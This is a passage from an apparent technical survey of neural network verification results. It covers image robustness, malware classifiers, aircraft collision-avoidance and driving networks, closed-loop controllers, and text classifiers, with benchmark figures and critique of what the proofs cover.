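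Three tools, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and Bright, settled 99 of the 100 instances, with 93 proofs and six counterexamples. The proofs are solid but cover very little camera movement. Ladner and colleagues give examples of 0.00001 metres and 0.00025 degrees. The first is a hundredth of a millimetre in either direction, so covering one centimetre would take about 500 such ranges end to end. That is feasible for movement along a single line, but quickly becomes impractical if the camera can move and turn in several ways at once, because the numbers of ranges needed for each kind of movement multiply together.

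### Are boxes of pixel changes worth verifying?

Critics object that a box of small, independent pixel changes does not describe a realistic threat. If a digit moves one pixel to the right, some pixels along its edges jump from black to white. This puts the new image far outside any box that a verifier can handle, although any person would read the same digit. Somebody who wants to fool a camera can put a sticker on the object and need not keep each pixel within one level of its old value. Wang and colleagues themselves motivate Neurify with a fatal crash in which a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky, a failure that a box around a known photograph does not describe.

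One reply is that pixel robustness is a minimal requirement, because something is wrong with a network if a change that nobody can see alters its decision. This seems right for systems that face an adversary. It is less clear for systems that face only ordinary noise, because the worst perturbation in a box is far more harmful than a typical random one. Suppose a score depends equally on all 784 pixels. If every pixel moves by ε in the harmful direction, the total effect is 784 times that of one pixel. If each pixel moves by ε up or down at random, most of the effects cancel, and the total is typically only √784 = 28 times that of one pixel. A network can therefore fail the worst-case test and still classify images from a noisy sensor well.

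Pixel boxes are also useful for comparing verifiers, because two research groups that use the same network, image and radius have the same query and can compare their results directly. With sheared digits, they would also have to use the same generator, since a different one could give a different answer. However, the network that is most robust by this measure is not necessarily the safest one to use.

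Two benchmarks support the argument that boxes are a base for richer kinds of change. MetaRoom turns camera motion into a box of pixel ranges, and the distribution-shift benchmark replaces pixels with a few numbers that control a generator. The same tools verify both. A proof for a box also covers some other measures of distance. For example, Wang and colleagues point out that every change whose Euclidean length is at most ε lies inside the box of radius ε.

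With richer sets, someone must also show that the generator produces the shears that occur in real handwriting, or that the point cloud reproduces what a camera would see, and a neural network verifier cannot check either claim.

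## What has been proved about malware classifiers?

A malware classifier decides whether a program is harmful, or which known family of harmful programs it belongs to. People who write malware want it to pass as harmless, so a guarantee against deliberate changes matters more here than for handwritten digits. The guarantee is also harder to state, because slightly altering a program's bytes may stop it from running, while an image is still an image after small changes to its pixels.

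### How a program becomes an input

Somebody has to choose the numbers that describe a program, and that choice determines what a "small change" means.

In Drebin, a collection of 129,013 Android apps, each feature is 1 if the app has a certain trait, such as requesting camera access or containing a particular network address, and 0 if it does not. The feature list is very long because every distinct permission, address or component name in the collection gets its own feature. The usual robustness query makes little sense for such features because a box of radius 0.1 around one app's features contains no other combination of zeros and ones.

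BODMAS, a collection of 134,435 harmful and harmless Windows programs, describes each program with 2,381 numbers. Some measure properties of the file, such as its size or its entropy (how random its bytes look), which the program's author can change slightly by adding data. Others are hashes, which are numbers computed from text such as a name. Similar names get unrelated hashes, so a slightly larger hash does not correspond to a slightly different program.

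Malimg is a collection of 9,339 malware samples from 25 families, each represented as a greyscale image. Each byte in the file is a number from 0 to 255, which sets the grey level of one pixel. Programs in the same family often share code, so their images have similar textures, and an image classifier can use these to tell the families apart. But changing a pixel by one grey level also changes a byte of the program by one. On Intel processors, the byte 116 can mean "jump if equal" and 117 "jump if not equal", so a change too small to see in the image can make the program take the opposite branch.

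### Adding permissions to Android malware

Wang and colleagues tested their verifier Neurify on three fully connected Drebin models with 545,334 input features. They wanted to prove that adding permissions to a malicious app, without changing what the app does, cannot make the model classify it as benign. If x is the app's feature list and S is the set of permission features that may change, the property is:

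for all x′: if x′_i = x_i for every i outside S, and x_i ≤ x′_i ≤ 1 for every i in S, then f_malware(x′) > f_benign(x′).

This query has far fewer varying inputs than the classifier has features. Suppose S contains 100 permissions that the app lacks. The other 545,234 features are then constants, and the verifier can fold them into the first-layer biases, which leaves a network with 100 inputs. The 2^100 combinations of permissions are still too many to try one by one, but each first-layer neuron depends on only 100 varying terms, so its range is narrower and it is more likely to be stable.

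Verification is also easier because the attacker can add features but not remove them. Permissions the app already has stay fixed, so they drop out of the query. Each remaining feature can only rise from 0 to 1, so a weight w shifts a neuron's input by an amount between 0 and w. A pixel that could move by 1 in either direction would produce a range twice as wide.

Wang and colleagues tested 100 randomly chosen malware apps and ran each query for up to an hour. They used five settings, from 10 to 200, which they do not define but which are probably the number of features allowed to change. Each cell below gives the number of apps proved safe, refuted and undecided.

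| Hidden layers | Accuracy | 10 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 97.61% | 100 / 0 / 0 | 98 / 1 / 1 | 97 / 3 / 0 | 86 / 5 / 9 | 77 / 12 / 11 |
| 200 and 10 | 98.53% | 100 / 0 / 0 | 96 / 4 / 0 | 90 / 4 / 6 | 81 / 6 / 13 | 70 / 8 / 22 |
| 200 and 200 | 99.01% | 100 / 0 / 0 | 89 / 4 / 7 | 74 / 4 / 22 | 23 / 4 / 73 | 11 / 15 / 74 |

These figures depend on a correction. The paper's summary table lists 458 safe and 21 violated properties for the smallest model, but its detailed table reverses the two numbers, as it does for the other two models. The summary table is almost certainly right. An attacker who can fool a model by choosing from 50 permissions can still do so with 50 more to choose from, so the number of violations should not fall as the number of permissions grows. In the detailed table, the row labelled "violated" falls from 100 to 11 on the largest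 model, so the table above swaps the detailed table's labels.

On this reading, Neurify proved 1,192 of the 1,500 queries, refuted 70 and left 238 undecided. The largest model at the two highest settings accounts for 147 of the undecided queries. That model is the most accurate of the three and the hardest to verify.

The accuracies are less impressive than they look, because about 95.7% of the apps in Drebin are benign, so a program that called every app benign would be about 95.7% accurate on the whole collection. The proofs also don't cover malware that the models miss even without added permissions. Neurify proved all 100 apps safe at the lowest setting, so every model must have classified all of them as malicious before any permissions were added.

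A verifier normally lets each feature take any value between 0 and 1, so a counterexample to robustness might set a permission's value to 0.4. The counterexample shows a real weakness only if every feature in it is 0 or 1.

### Numeric features of Windows programs

Permissions are an unusually simple case because an author can add one without changing the rest of the app. Robinette, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Case Study*, studied how to handle features that differ widely in kind and scale. They trained three small classifiers on BODMAS to separate malicious from benign files, each about 99% accurate, and checked 100 files with the verifiers NNV and nnenum.

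A single radius would not work, since some features run from 0 to 1 and others from 0 to 4.3 billion. Robinette and colleagues therefore let each feature change by a fixed percentage of its own range. They also argued that a change should be "meaningful" for the feature, and repeated the test varying only some features. They list 5 continuous features, such as entropy, and 34 discrete ones, mostly counts. The table shows the certified accuracy (the share of files that the network classifies correctly and the tool proves robust) that nnenum reached at the largest change in each test.

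| Features that vary | Largest change | No hidden layer | 4 hidden neurons | 16 hidden neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.1% | 19% | 31% | 34% |
| Discrete and continuous | 0.1% | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| Discrete | 1% | 68% | 90% | 92% |
| Continuous | 10% | 56% | 81% | 82% |

Robinette and colleagues use the most striking result, the jump from 19% to 96% in the first column, to show how much the choice of features matters. Part of the jump is automatic, though. When 39 features vary instead of 2,381, the new box lies inside the old one, so certified accuracy can't fall. Picking 39 features at random might also have raised it considerably.

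The percentages are hard to interpret too, because the same percentage can allow very different amounts of change in different features. Robinette and colleagues give the example of a feature that ranges from 3 to 567, for which 0.1% is ±0.56. If that feature is a count, the original value is the only whole number within those bounds, so the proof covers no real change to it. For a feature that runs up to 4.3 billion, 0.1% is 4.3 million.

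Only 43% of the files in BODMAS are malicious, and the sample of 100 reflects that mix. Robustness around a benign file protects against false alarms but does not stop malware from evading detection. According to VeriVITAL's *Malware Detection*, a tutorial for NNV, the samples date from August 2019 to September 2020 and cover 581 families. A local proof around one of those files does not cover malware families that appeared later.

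### MalBeWare

VNN-COMP has included a malware benchmark, MalBeWare, since at least 2025. Grandel, Leach and Johnson (2025), in *Improving Neural Network Malware Classifiers*, say that MalBeWare brought earlier work on verifying malware classifiers into the competition. Kaulen and colleagues report that the benchmark's networks have between 102,000 and 1.5 million parameters and about 4,000 varying inputs.

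Those sizes closely match three networks that Robinette and colleagues trained on Malimg. They shrank each image to 64 by 64 pixels, giving 4,096 inputs. Their simplest network connects these directly to 25 outputs, one per family, so it has 4,096 × 25 + 25 = 102,425 parameters. Their largest has a convolutional layer with 16 filters, which gives about 1.54 million parameters if the filters are 3 by 3 and the layer adds no padding. MalBeWare therefore probably uses these networks or very similar ones.

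In the 2024 tests, Robinette and colleagues checked 125 images, five from each family. The table gives certified accuracy using nnenum, with radii in grey levels.

| Network | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 | Average time at radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hidden layer | 90% | 86% | 82% | 4 seconds |
| 4 filters | 94% | 80% | 66% | 11 seconds |
| 16 filters | 90% | 86% | 64% | 43 seconds |

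Robinette and colleagues attribute part of the decline to timeouts, so the larger networks are not necessarily less robust. NNV took 710 seconds per image for the largest network at radius 3.

A network without a hidden layer is linear and needs no relaxation, so two correct tools should agree on it. NNV and nnenum agreed on the linear BODMAS classifier in all 12 tests. On the linear Malimg network, however, NNV certified 85%, 83% and 79% at the three radii, while nnenum certified 90%, 86% and 82%. The cause is unclear, but the tools may have received slightly different input boxes, or NNV may have compared the class scores less precisely.

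The averages also hide large differences between families. At radius 2, NNV certified all five images on all three networks for 14 of the 25 families, but none on any network for Autorun.K and Swizzor.gen!I. A shortage of training data does not explain this, because NNV certified all of Skintrim.N's images on every network even though that family had only 55 training images, the fewest of any.

By 2026 the benchmark had become easy. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN settled all 150 instances, proving 121 and finding counterexamples for the other 29. SuperSimple, the baseline that never splits a case, settled 149, as did NeuralSAT and Bright. Splitting cases therefore added at most one proof, which is unsurprising if the networks have at most one hidden layer.

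The tools differed more in finding counterexamples. NNV proved 119 properties, almost as many as the winner, but found only 17 of the 29 counterexamples. In 2024 it searched by trying 500 random points in the box, which can easily miss a counterexample that a gradient-based attack would find.

If MalBeWare uses the Malimg networks, its properties concern the family of a file already known to be malware. A counterexample then shows a network misclassifying one family as another. That error would matter to an analyst who wants to know what an infection does or who wrote it, but it would not let the program pass as harmless, because Malimg contains no harmless programs.

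GREiA's 2026 benchmark, *A Malware Detection Model as a Benchmark for Neural Network Verification*, returns to yes-or-no features. It supplies a detector and the properties to verify in the competition's formats. The file names suggest that the inputs record whether each of 1,000 short sequences occurs in a program.

### Does a proof about features cover real programs?

An attacker does not edit features. The attacker edits a program, which must still run and still do its harm, and a feature extractor then turns the result into numbers. Let T(p) be the set of working programs that an attacker could make from a malicious program p, and let φ be the feature extractor. The guarantee that a defender wants is:

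for all p′ in T(p): f classifies φ(p′) as malicious.

A proof over a set X of feature lists gives this guarantee only if X contains φ(p′) for every p′ in T(p). Nobody can compute T(p) exactly, because no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs behave alike.

A box of byte values approximates T(p) poorly because it includes too much and also leaves too much out. Most of the pictures in the box correspond to broken programs, so a counterexample may be harmless. Inserting a few bytes near the start of a file shifts everything after them, which can change many pixels by far more than three grey levels. This can put the picture well outside the box even though the program may work exactly as before.

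Shrinking the picture also affects which file edits a proof covers. In a one-megabyte file, each of the 4,096 pixels stands for 256 bytes. If the shrinking step averages those bytes, an attacker could change one unused byte in each group to any value and move every pixel by less than one grey level. A proof at radius 1 would then cover some real edits, although nobody chose the radius for that reason.

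The match is much better for permissions. Requesting another permission leaves an app's code alone, so X describes a change that an attacker can actually make. But T(p) also contains many other changes. The attacker could rewrite the code, rename its components or move the harmful part somewhere the extractor does not look. Robinette and colleagues note that malware authors encrypt or compress their code to defeat analysis of the file, and that some malware behaves differently when it detects that it is being monitored. Either tactic can change many features at once, and both take effect before the network receives any input.

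### Properties based on the structure of a file

One way to narrow the gap is to define distance by edits to the file instead of changes to its feature values. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (Chen, Wang, She and Jana, 2020) does this for PDF files, which are trees of objects with branches for pages, metadata and so on. The distance between two files is the number of branches directly below the root that differ, however much each one has changed. All the pages are in one branch, so a property that covers insertions into a single branch covers any number of added pages. Covering the same edit in feature space would require an enormous radius.

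Chen and colleagues stated robustness properties for both insertions and deletions, and trained a PDF malware classifier to satisfy them. Its accuracy was 99.74%, and its verified robust accuracy averaged 92.27% over three properties. This robustness came with more false alarms, as the classifier flagged 0.56% of harmless files, compared with under 0.1% for the best ordinary PDF classifiers.

They also tested attackers who were not limited to the changes covered by the proof. These attackers could still evade the classifier, but they needed up to 21 times as many basic edits, such as insertions and deletions, as they did against the baseline models. This is probably the best evidence so far that proving robustness to a narrow set of changes can also help against attackers who make other changes. However, it is an experimental result about particular attacks, which the proof does not cover.

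### Classifiers that additions cannot fool

A monotonic detector, whose malware score never falls when a feature rises, offers a stronger guarantee against additions. If it flags a program because the score is above some threshold, it will still flag the program after any additions that only raise features, since these cannot lower the score. This proof covers every program and any number of such additions, whereas Neurify had to run a separate query for each app and each setting.

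A designer can make a ReLU network monotonic by allowing no negative weights, though the biases can have any sign. Increasing an input then never lowers any layer's outputs, so no verifier has to search for counterexamples. Proving monotonicity for an ordinary network requires the kind of two-input query that VNN-LIB 2.0 introduced.

The restriction lowers accuracy because the detector can no longer treat anything in a program as evidence that it is harmless. For example, a detector might use the score 3a + 2b − 4c, where a and b are suspicious traits and c is a library that mostly appears in harmless apps. A program with both suspicious traits scores 5, and adding the library lowers this to 1. A monotonic detector cannot lower the score for c, so attackers gain nothing by adding the library, but the detector also loses evidence that many apps with a and b are harmless.

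Incer, Theodorides, Afroz and Wagner measured this loss in detection on more than a million Windows programs in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (2018). Their monotonic classifier detected 62% of malware at a false-alarm rate of 1%, about 13% less than an ordinary classifier with unrestricted features. Many defenders would find that loss too large if the monotonic classifier were their only detector. Using it as one of several detectors seems more reasonable, since an attacker would then have to do more than pad the file with harmless material.

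The guarantee also depends on choosing features whose values cannot fall when an attacker adds content to a file. The presence of a particular string meets this requirement, but average entropy does not, because an attacker can lower it by adding very regular data. Monotonicity also gives no protection when an attacker removes a suspicious trait or hides it, for example by encrypting the code. The deletion properties of Chen and colleagues address some removals, but only within the file tree and only up to the number of branches each property allows.

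## What has been proved about networks that steer aircraft and cars?

Collision avoidance between aircraft was an early practical test for tools such as Reluplex, because the inputs are a few distances, angles and speeds for which an engineer can specify the right advice. Correct behavior is harder to specify for networks that steer by camera, because nobody can write "the road bends sharply to the right" as a list of limits on pixel values. Much of the work on driving and taxiing is about getting around this problem.

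### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu advises an unmanned aircraft how to turn when another aircraft, the intruder, comes close. The original version looks up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. Researchers trained 45 small networks to imitate the table in less than 3 megabytes, and verifiers analyze these networks, which are a research prototype. The plans to equip more than 30,000 aircraft, which Wang and colleagues describe as plans for ACAS Xu, concern the wider ACAS X family, which uses tables.

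Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers. Its five inputs are the distance to the intruder, the intruder's bearing and relative heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left and right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. It chooses among the 45 networks based on its previous advice and the time left before the aircraft lose vertical separation.

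One of the ten standard properties, property 3, concerns an intruder that is straight ahead and closing. Katz and colleagues define this situation as follows:

- The distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet.
- The intruder's bearing is within 0.06 radians (3.4 degrees) of straight ahead.
- Its relative heading is at least 3.10 radians, where π (about 3.14) would be exactly head-on.
- The aircraft fly at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder at 960 or more.

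For every such input, at least one of the four turns must score lower than "clear of conflict". A left turn may have the lowest score in one part of the region and a right turn in another, so the verifier has to check the four comparisons together. In image robustness, by contrast, the correct class must outscore every other class throughout the region, so the verifier can check the other classes one at a time.

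Property 3 rules out a glaring error, but it does not show that the aircraft avoids a collision. At these speeds the aircraft close 1,800 feet in less than a second, which is too little time for any turn to help much. The property also covers only roughly one part in 40 million of the possible inputs, because the networks accept distances up to 60,760 feet, all angles, and speeds up to 1,200 feet per second.

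The competition applies properties 1 to 4 to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which makes 186 instances. Some of the properties are false, but a counterexample does not always mean that a network is faulty. For example, Katz and colleagues left out three networks when they tested property 3, probably because those networks handle encounters where the aircraft stay vertically separated for a long time. "Clear of conflict" can be good advice in such encounters.

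### From days to seconds

Reluplex took days to check some of these properties. The table shows the times that Wang and colleagues reported for six of them when they introduced Neurify. Properties 1 to 4 apply to many networks, so their times are probably totals across those networks.

| Property | Reluplex | ReluVal | Neurify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 5.1 days | 4.1 hours | 7.6 minutes |
| 2 | 1.4 days | 1.4 days | 4.6 hours |
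| 3 | 9.7 hours | 5.3 hours | 10 minutes |
| 4 | 3.9 hours | 7.4 minutes | 55 seconds |
| 6 | 2.6 days | 47 seconds | 1.5 seconds |
| 7 | over 1 day | 2.6 hours | 9.4 minutes |

Reluplex ran out of time on properties 1 and 7. It stopped early on property 2 because of a rounding bug, so its time for that property is too low.

The average speed-ups that researchers quote can mislead, because the gain varies widely between properties. ReluVal was 200 times faster than Reluplex on average, but the gain was much smaller on some of the slowest properties. Over all 15 properties in the Neurify comparison (the ten standard ones and five that Wang and colleagues added), Reluplex ran for at least 17.5 days and ReluVal for 49 hours, a factor of about nine. Neurify took 5.4 hours, 4.6 of them on property 2. The Neurify paper describes a 5,000-times speed-up over Reluplex as the average in one place and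 the maximum in another. Neither description quite fits its detailed results, where the factor ranges from about 8 to almost 150,000, with a median near 1,100.

Ladner and colleagues report that by 2026 α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck could each settle all 186 instances within a limit of 116 seconds per instance. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47. NeuralSAT and nnenum also proved all 139 but missed three counterexamples each. The first 45 instances appear to be property 1 on each of the 45 networks. PyRAT proved each of them in 1.1 to 2.8 seconds, and all 45 in less than two minutes in total. Reluplex had not finished the same task after five days.

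Some of the gain comes from hardware. PyRAT ran on a machine with a GPU and 32 virtual processors, whereas the 2018 comparison used 8 processor cores. Bounds alone are still not enough, since SuperSimple, which never splits a case, proved only 54 of the 139 true properties.

### Comparing two aircraft networks

The 2026 competition added two ACAS Xu benchmarks that exist only in VNN-LIB 2.0. Ladner and colleagues give results for both but don't describe them, so readers have to infer their content from the names.

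The first, isomorphic ACAS Xu, probably tests whether two networks with the same structure but different weights give similar outputs. α,β-CROWN solved all 50 instances, proving 46 and finding counterexamples for the other four. PyRAT proved 40, Vibecheck 34 and CORA 28. The gaps between tools are much larger than on the original benchmark, although the networks are no bigger. This is probably because the verifier has to bound the difference between two networks' outputs on the same input, which brings back the dependency problem.

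The second, monotonic ACAS Xu, presumably tests whether the networks are monotonic in some input. All 50 properties are false, which is unsurprising because nobody trained the networks to be monotonic. The benchmark therefore tests only how well a tool finds counterexamples, not how well it proves monotonicity. Four tools found all 50 counterexamples.

### Steering from a camera image

DAVE, a driving network modelled on NVIDIA's DAVE-2, takes a colour image of 100 by 100 pixels (30,000 numbers) and outputs a steering angle. It has 10,276 ReLUs, about 34 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. Wang and colleagues trained it on the Udacity self-driving dataset and describe Neurify as the first tool to check properties of such a large driving network.

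A steering network outputs an angle rather than a class, so the property being verified limits how far that angle may move. Wang and colleagues considered the network safe around an image if no permitted change to the image could shift the steering angle by 30 degrees or more. They tested ten random images and allowed 3,600 seconds per query. The results below give the number of images at each setting for which safety was proved, refuted or left undecided.

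| Permitted change | Results (proved / refuted / undecided) |
|---|---|
| Each pixel by up to ε (L∞) | ε = 1: 5/0/5; ε = 2: 1/2/7; ε = 5: 0/7/3; ε = 8: 0/10/0; ε = 10: 0/10/0 |
| Brightness by up to ε | ε = 10: 10/0/0; ε = 70: 3/3/4; ε = 80: 2/5/3; ε = 90: 1/6/3; ε = 100: 1/7/2 |
| Contrast by a factor between 1 and ε | ε = 0.2: 0/7/3; ε = 0.5: 1/2/7; ε = 0.99: 10/0/0; ε = 1.01: 10/0/0; ε = 2.5: 0/5/5 |

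They also tested changes with a limited L1 norm, the total size of the changes across all pixels, so an attacker can alter a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly. Across all four kinds of change, the paper's summary lists 80 proofs, 82 counterexamples and 58 timeouts.

In the L∞ tests, changing each pixel by at most two grey levels could move the steering by 30 degrees or more on two of the ten images, and changes of up to eight grey levels could do so on all ten. The 30-degree limit is generous, since the proofs would count a car that steers 25 degrees off course as safe, even though it could easily leave the road. Ten images are too few to say much about the network in general, because five proofs out of ten are compatible with a true share of provably safe images anywhere from about a fifth to four fifths.

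At ε = 10, Neurify proved all ten images safe against changes in brightness but refuted the safety of all ten in the L∞ test. The paper defines both conditions as the same box around the image, but the results make sense only if a change in brightness shifts every pixel by the same amount, so that only one number varies. Contrast also varies one number, a factor that multiplies every pixel. Even with only one number varying, Neurify left four of the ten images undecided after an hour when the brightness could change by 70 grey levels.

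### Traffic signs

The 2026 competition's traffic-sign benchmark uses binarised networks, in which weights, activations or both can only be −1 or 1. These networks need little memory and energy, which is useful in a car. The benchmark's three networks sort German road signs into 43 classes, with accuracies of 96%, 95% and 82%. The designers chose three test images for each network and paired each image with five radii from 1 to 15, making 45 instances with a time limit of 480 seconds each.

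No tool proved any of the 45 instances. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36, Vibecheck to 22 and PyRAT to one, while the other tools settled none. α,β-CROWN left nine instances open. An image with no counterexample would account for five of those, one at each radius, so at least eight of the nine images have a counterexample at radius 15 or below.

Binarised networks are hard both to prove robust and to attack, because their activation function is the sign function, which jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. When a ReLU's input range narrows, so does the gap between the ReLU and the straight lines that a verifier uses to enclose it. A straight line that stays above the sign function must be at least 1 at zero, but the function is −1 just to the left of zero, so the error there is at least 2 however narrow the range. Attacks struggle because the sign function is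 flat everywhere except at the jump, so its gradient doesn't indicate which way to change a pixel. Because so many of the properties are false, the results provide little evidence of how well tools could verify a binarised network that was robust.

A second benchmark, CCTSDB, appears to use a YOLO-type detector of Chinese traffic signs. Only two of its inputs vary, and four tools settled all 39 instances, proving 11 and finding counterexamples for 28. The networks have about 100,000 parameters, so size alone does not explain why one traffic-sign benchmark is fully settled and the other has no proofs.

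### Replacing the camera with a generator

An image generator lets an engineer write a property in terms of a scene instead of its pixels. The distribution-shift benchmark uses this approach for sheared digits, and two benchmarks from Stony Brook University use it for vehicles.

In LinearizeNN, a network steers an aircraft along a taxiway from camera images. A trained generator placed in front of the network takes the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers that account for variation in the surroundings. It produces an image, which the network turns into a steering command.

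The verifier therefore has four inputs to split instead of thousands of pixels. The engineer can also state the property in useful terms, such as which commands are right for a given range of positions and headings.

The properties in LinearizeNN require the command to stay within a margin of a linear function of the inputs. Eight tools that use sound methods settled all 60 instances, proving 59 and finding a counterexample to the other. SuperSimple proved only 14, so most of the proofs needed splitting even though the networks have few inputs.

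The cGAN benchmark uses a similar arrangement for a car that follows another vehicle. The generator takes a distance and four numbers that describe the environment, and produces a camera image of a vehicle at that distance. A second network estimates the distance from the image, and the property to verify is that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled 20 of the 21 instances, with eight proofs and 12 counterexamples. Although the generator has only five inputs, NNV and CORA did not prove the property in any instance. The largest networks have 68 million parameters.

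As with the sheared digits, the proof covers only images that the generator can make, which may not include a wet taxiway. The engineer also chooses how far the environmental inputs may vary. In LinearizeNN they range from −0.8 to 0.8, and the proof does not cover images the generator makes from inputs outside that range.

The generator may also draw the wrong scene. Given a position two metres left of the centre line, it might produce the image for an aircraft three metres left. The proof would then pair the right command with the wrong image. In the cGAN benchmark, the network that estimates the distance was trained together with the generator, so their outputs could be consistent with each other but wrong for a real photograph. Comparing generated images with real ones can expose such errors, but it cannot extend the proof to real images.

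### From one decision to a whole trip

Every result so far concerns a single decision. A vehicle makes many decisions a second, and each one changes the situation it faces next. A network can satisfy a property at every step and still steer the vehicle off the road through small errors in the same direction. A single bad command may also be harmless if the next one corrects it. Proving that a whole trip is safe requires closed-loop verification, which combines the network with a model of how the vehicle moves.

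Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one in front, shows the difference because it appears in both kinds of competition. In the neural network competition, α,β-CROWN answered all 50 queries, with 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples. PyRAT and Vibecheck each reported 17 counterexamples, including at least one for a query that α,β-CROWN reported as proved. All three avoided a penalty, probably because the rules give credit for a counterexample that misses the output condition by up to 0.0001 but don't penalise a tool that reports a proof in such a case.

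In the closed-loop version, the car in front suddenly brakes, and a small network chooses the following car's acceleration ten times a second. The property is that the gap between the cars stays above 10 plus 1.4 times the following car's speed for the next five seconds. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compared four tools on this and 11 other control tasks, and all four proved the property, in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds. The proofs cover 50 consecutive decisions, but only for one pattern of braking and for starting speeds within a band 0.2 wide for each car.

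A closed-loop tool starts with a set of possible states, such as positions and speeds. It bounds the network's commands over that set, uses the equations of motion to compute a set that contains every possible next state, then repeats the process from that new set. Any overestimate carries over into the next step. Suppose a vehicle is x metres off its line, with x between −1 and 1, and its controller moves it back by half that distance. The true range halves to [−0.5, 0.5]. But if the tool keeps only the range of the command, [−0.5, 0.5], and drops its dependence on x, it adds the two ranges and gets [−1.5, 1.5]. After ten steps the computed range is ±58 metres, while the vehicle is within a millimetre of its line. The tools therefore keep formulas that link commands to states, and some use CROWN to compute them.

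LinearizeNN involves proving that a controller stays within a margin of a linear function. Once a verifier has proved this, an engineer can analyse the vehicle's trajectory using the linear function and the margin instead of the network.

The tools attempted different numbers of instances, and the organisers do not rank them:

| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 14 | 7 | 2 |
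| CROWN-Reach | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| immrax | 4 | 2 | 0 |

CORA's proof for balancing a pole on a cart covers a smaller set of starting states than the task specifies. The results table lists immrax's attitude control result as refuted, but the text describes it as verified.

VerticalCAS is the closest relative of ACAS Xu among these tasks. Every second, one of nine small networks advises a pilot to climb, descend or hold back. The aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above an intruder and is descending, and the property is that the two stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for ten seconds. The pilot may respond to the advice more or less strongly. Sasaki and colleagues report the same verdicts from CORA and CROWN-Reach:

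| Initial descent (feet per second) | Middle response | Worst response |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | Proved | Proved |
| 22.5 | Proved | Refuted |
| 25.5 | Refuted | Refuted |
| 28.5 | Refuted | Refuted |

The refutations in the last two rows come from cases where no advice could have satisfied the property. In one example, an aircraft is 129 feet above the intruder and descending at 25.5 feet per second. The strongest pull-up in the model is a third of normal gravity, or 10.7 feet per second squared. After one second the gap is 129 − 25.5 + 5.4 = 108.9 feet, and the descent has slowed to 14.8 feet per second. After two seconds the gap is 108.9 − 14.8 + 5.4 = 99.5 feet, which is below the required 100 feet. A violation also doesn't mean a near miss, because the aircraft start 25 seconds apart horizontally and are still 15 seconds apart when the test ends. The case of 22.5 feet per second is more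 informative, because the strongest pull-up would have kept the aircraft more than 100 feet apart and the weakest one did not.

A closed-loop proof also depends on the model's timing, and may not hold if the controller updates its command at a different rate. Three tools proved that a controller brings a pendulum into its target range within half a second when it issues a new command every 0.05 seconds. immrax, which models the command as changing continuously, found a counterexample.

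The networks in these tasks are small, with at most about a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, and none takes camera images as input. Even so, a spacecraft docking task remains unsolved. Its speed limit depends on the distance to the other craft, and the range of positions CORA computed grew too wide to be useful, although simulated runs looked stable. Sasaki and colleagues also found that the returning tools could settle almost the same instances as in 2025, though JuliaReach became much faster on several of them.

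### What aviation authorities expect

Aircraft makers need approval from a certification authority before they can use a neural network in a safety-critical function. In April 2023, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published a joint technical report, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance*. In a benchmark description that Ladner and colleagues reproduce, Collins cites the report and calls checks of correctness and robustness a crucial step towards showing that a network has no unintended functions. This is a manufacturer's view of what approval will require, not a rule that accepts a verifier's proof as evidence.

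The benchmark has three convolutional networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft component will last from recent in-flight sensor readings. Some properties require the estimate to stay stable when a few readings change by 5% to 40%. Others require it to move in the right direction as a reading changes, or to stay in an expected range under given conditions. Seven tools settled all 62 instances in 2026, with 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples. An airline could use such a network to plan maintenance on the ground, where an engineer has time to question the estimate.

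## Do the methods reach text classifiers and transformers?

Text does not fit the pixel model because words are discrete. Any point in a box of pixel values is an image, or very close to one, but no sentence lies halfway between "Are you a robot?" and "Are you human?" A text network first turns its input into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a verifier has to draw its box around those numbers. Most points in the box do not correspond to any sentence. Embeddings can also place two sentences with the same meaning far apart, and two with different meanings close together. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, call these mismatches the embedding gap.

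Much of the earlier work treats each word separately. If a film review has 20 words and each has five permitted substitutes, there are 6^20, or about 4 × 10^15, versions of the review. A verifier can enclose each word's six embeddings in a box and bound the classifier over all 20 boxes at once. According to Casadio and colleagues, Jia and colleagues did this in 2019 with interval arithmetic, on networks with roughly 100,000 parameters. Such a proof covers every combination of substitutes, but not a version with an extra word or a different word order. Somebody also has to choose substitutes that keep the meaning, and even replacing "good" with "best" can change whether one sentence follows from another.

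### Boxes around paraphrases

The competition benchmark safeNLP, which members of the same group proposed, uses embeddings of whole sentences. It has two classifiers. One recognises questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, because EU legislation requires chatbots to disclose this. The other recognises medical queries, so that a chatbot can avoid giving harmful advice. The designers built each query as follows:

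1. Take a sentence from the class to be recognised, such as "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?"
2. Generate variations with typing errors, with missing, repeated or reordered words, and with new wording from a language model called Vicuna.
3. Turn each variation into 30 numbers, using a network called Sentence-BERT.
4. Draw the smallest box that contains all of these points.

The property holds if the classifier assigns every point in the box to the right class. The classifier has 30 inputs, 128 hidden ReLUs and two outputs, for a total of 4,226 parameters. Ladner and colleagues report that verifiers settled all 1,080 instances in 2026, proving 418 and refuting 662, with a limit of 20 seconds per instance.

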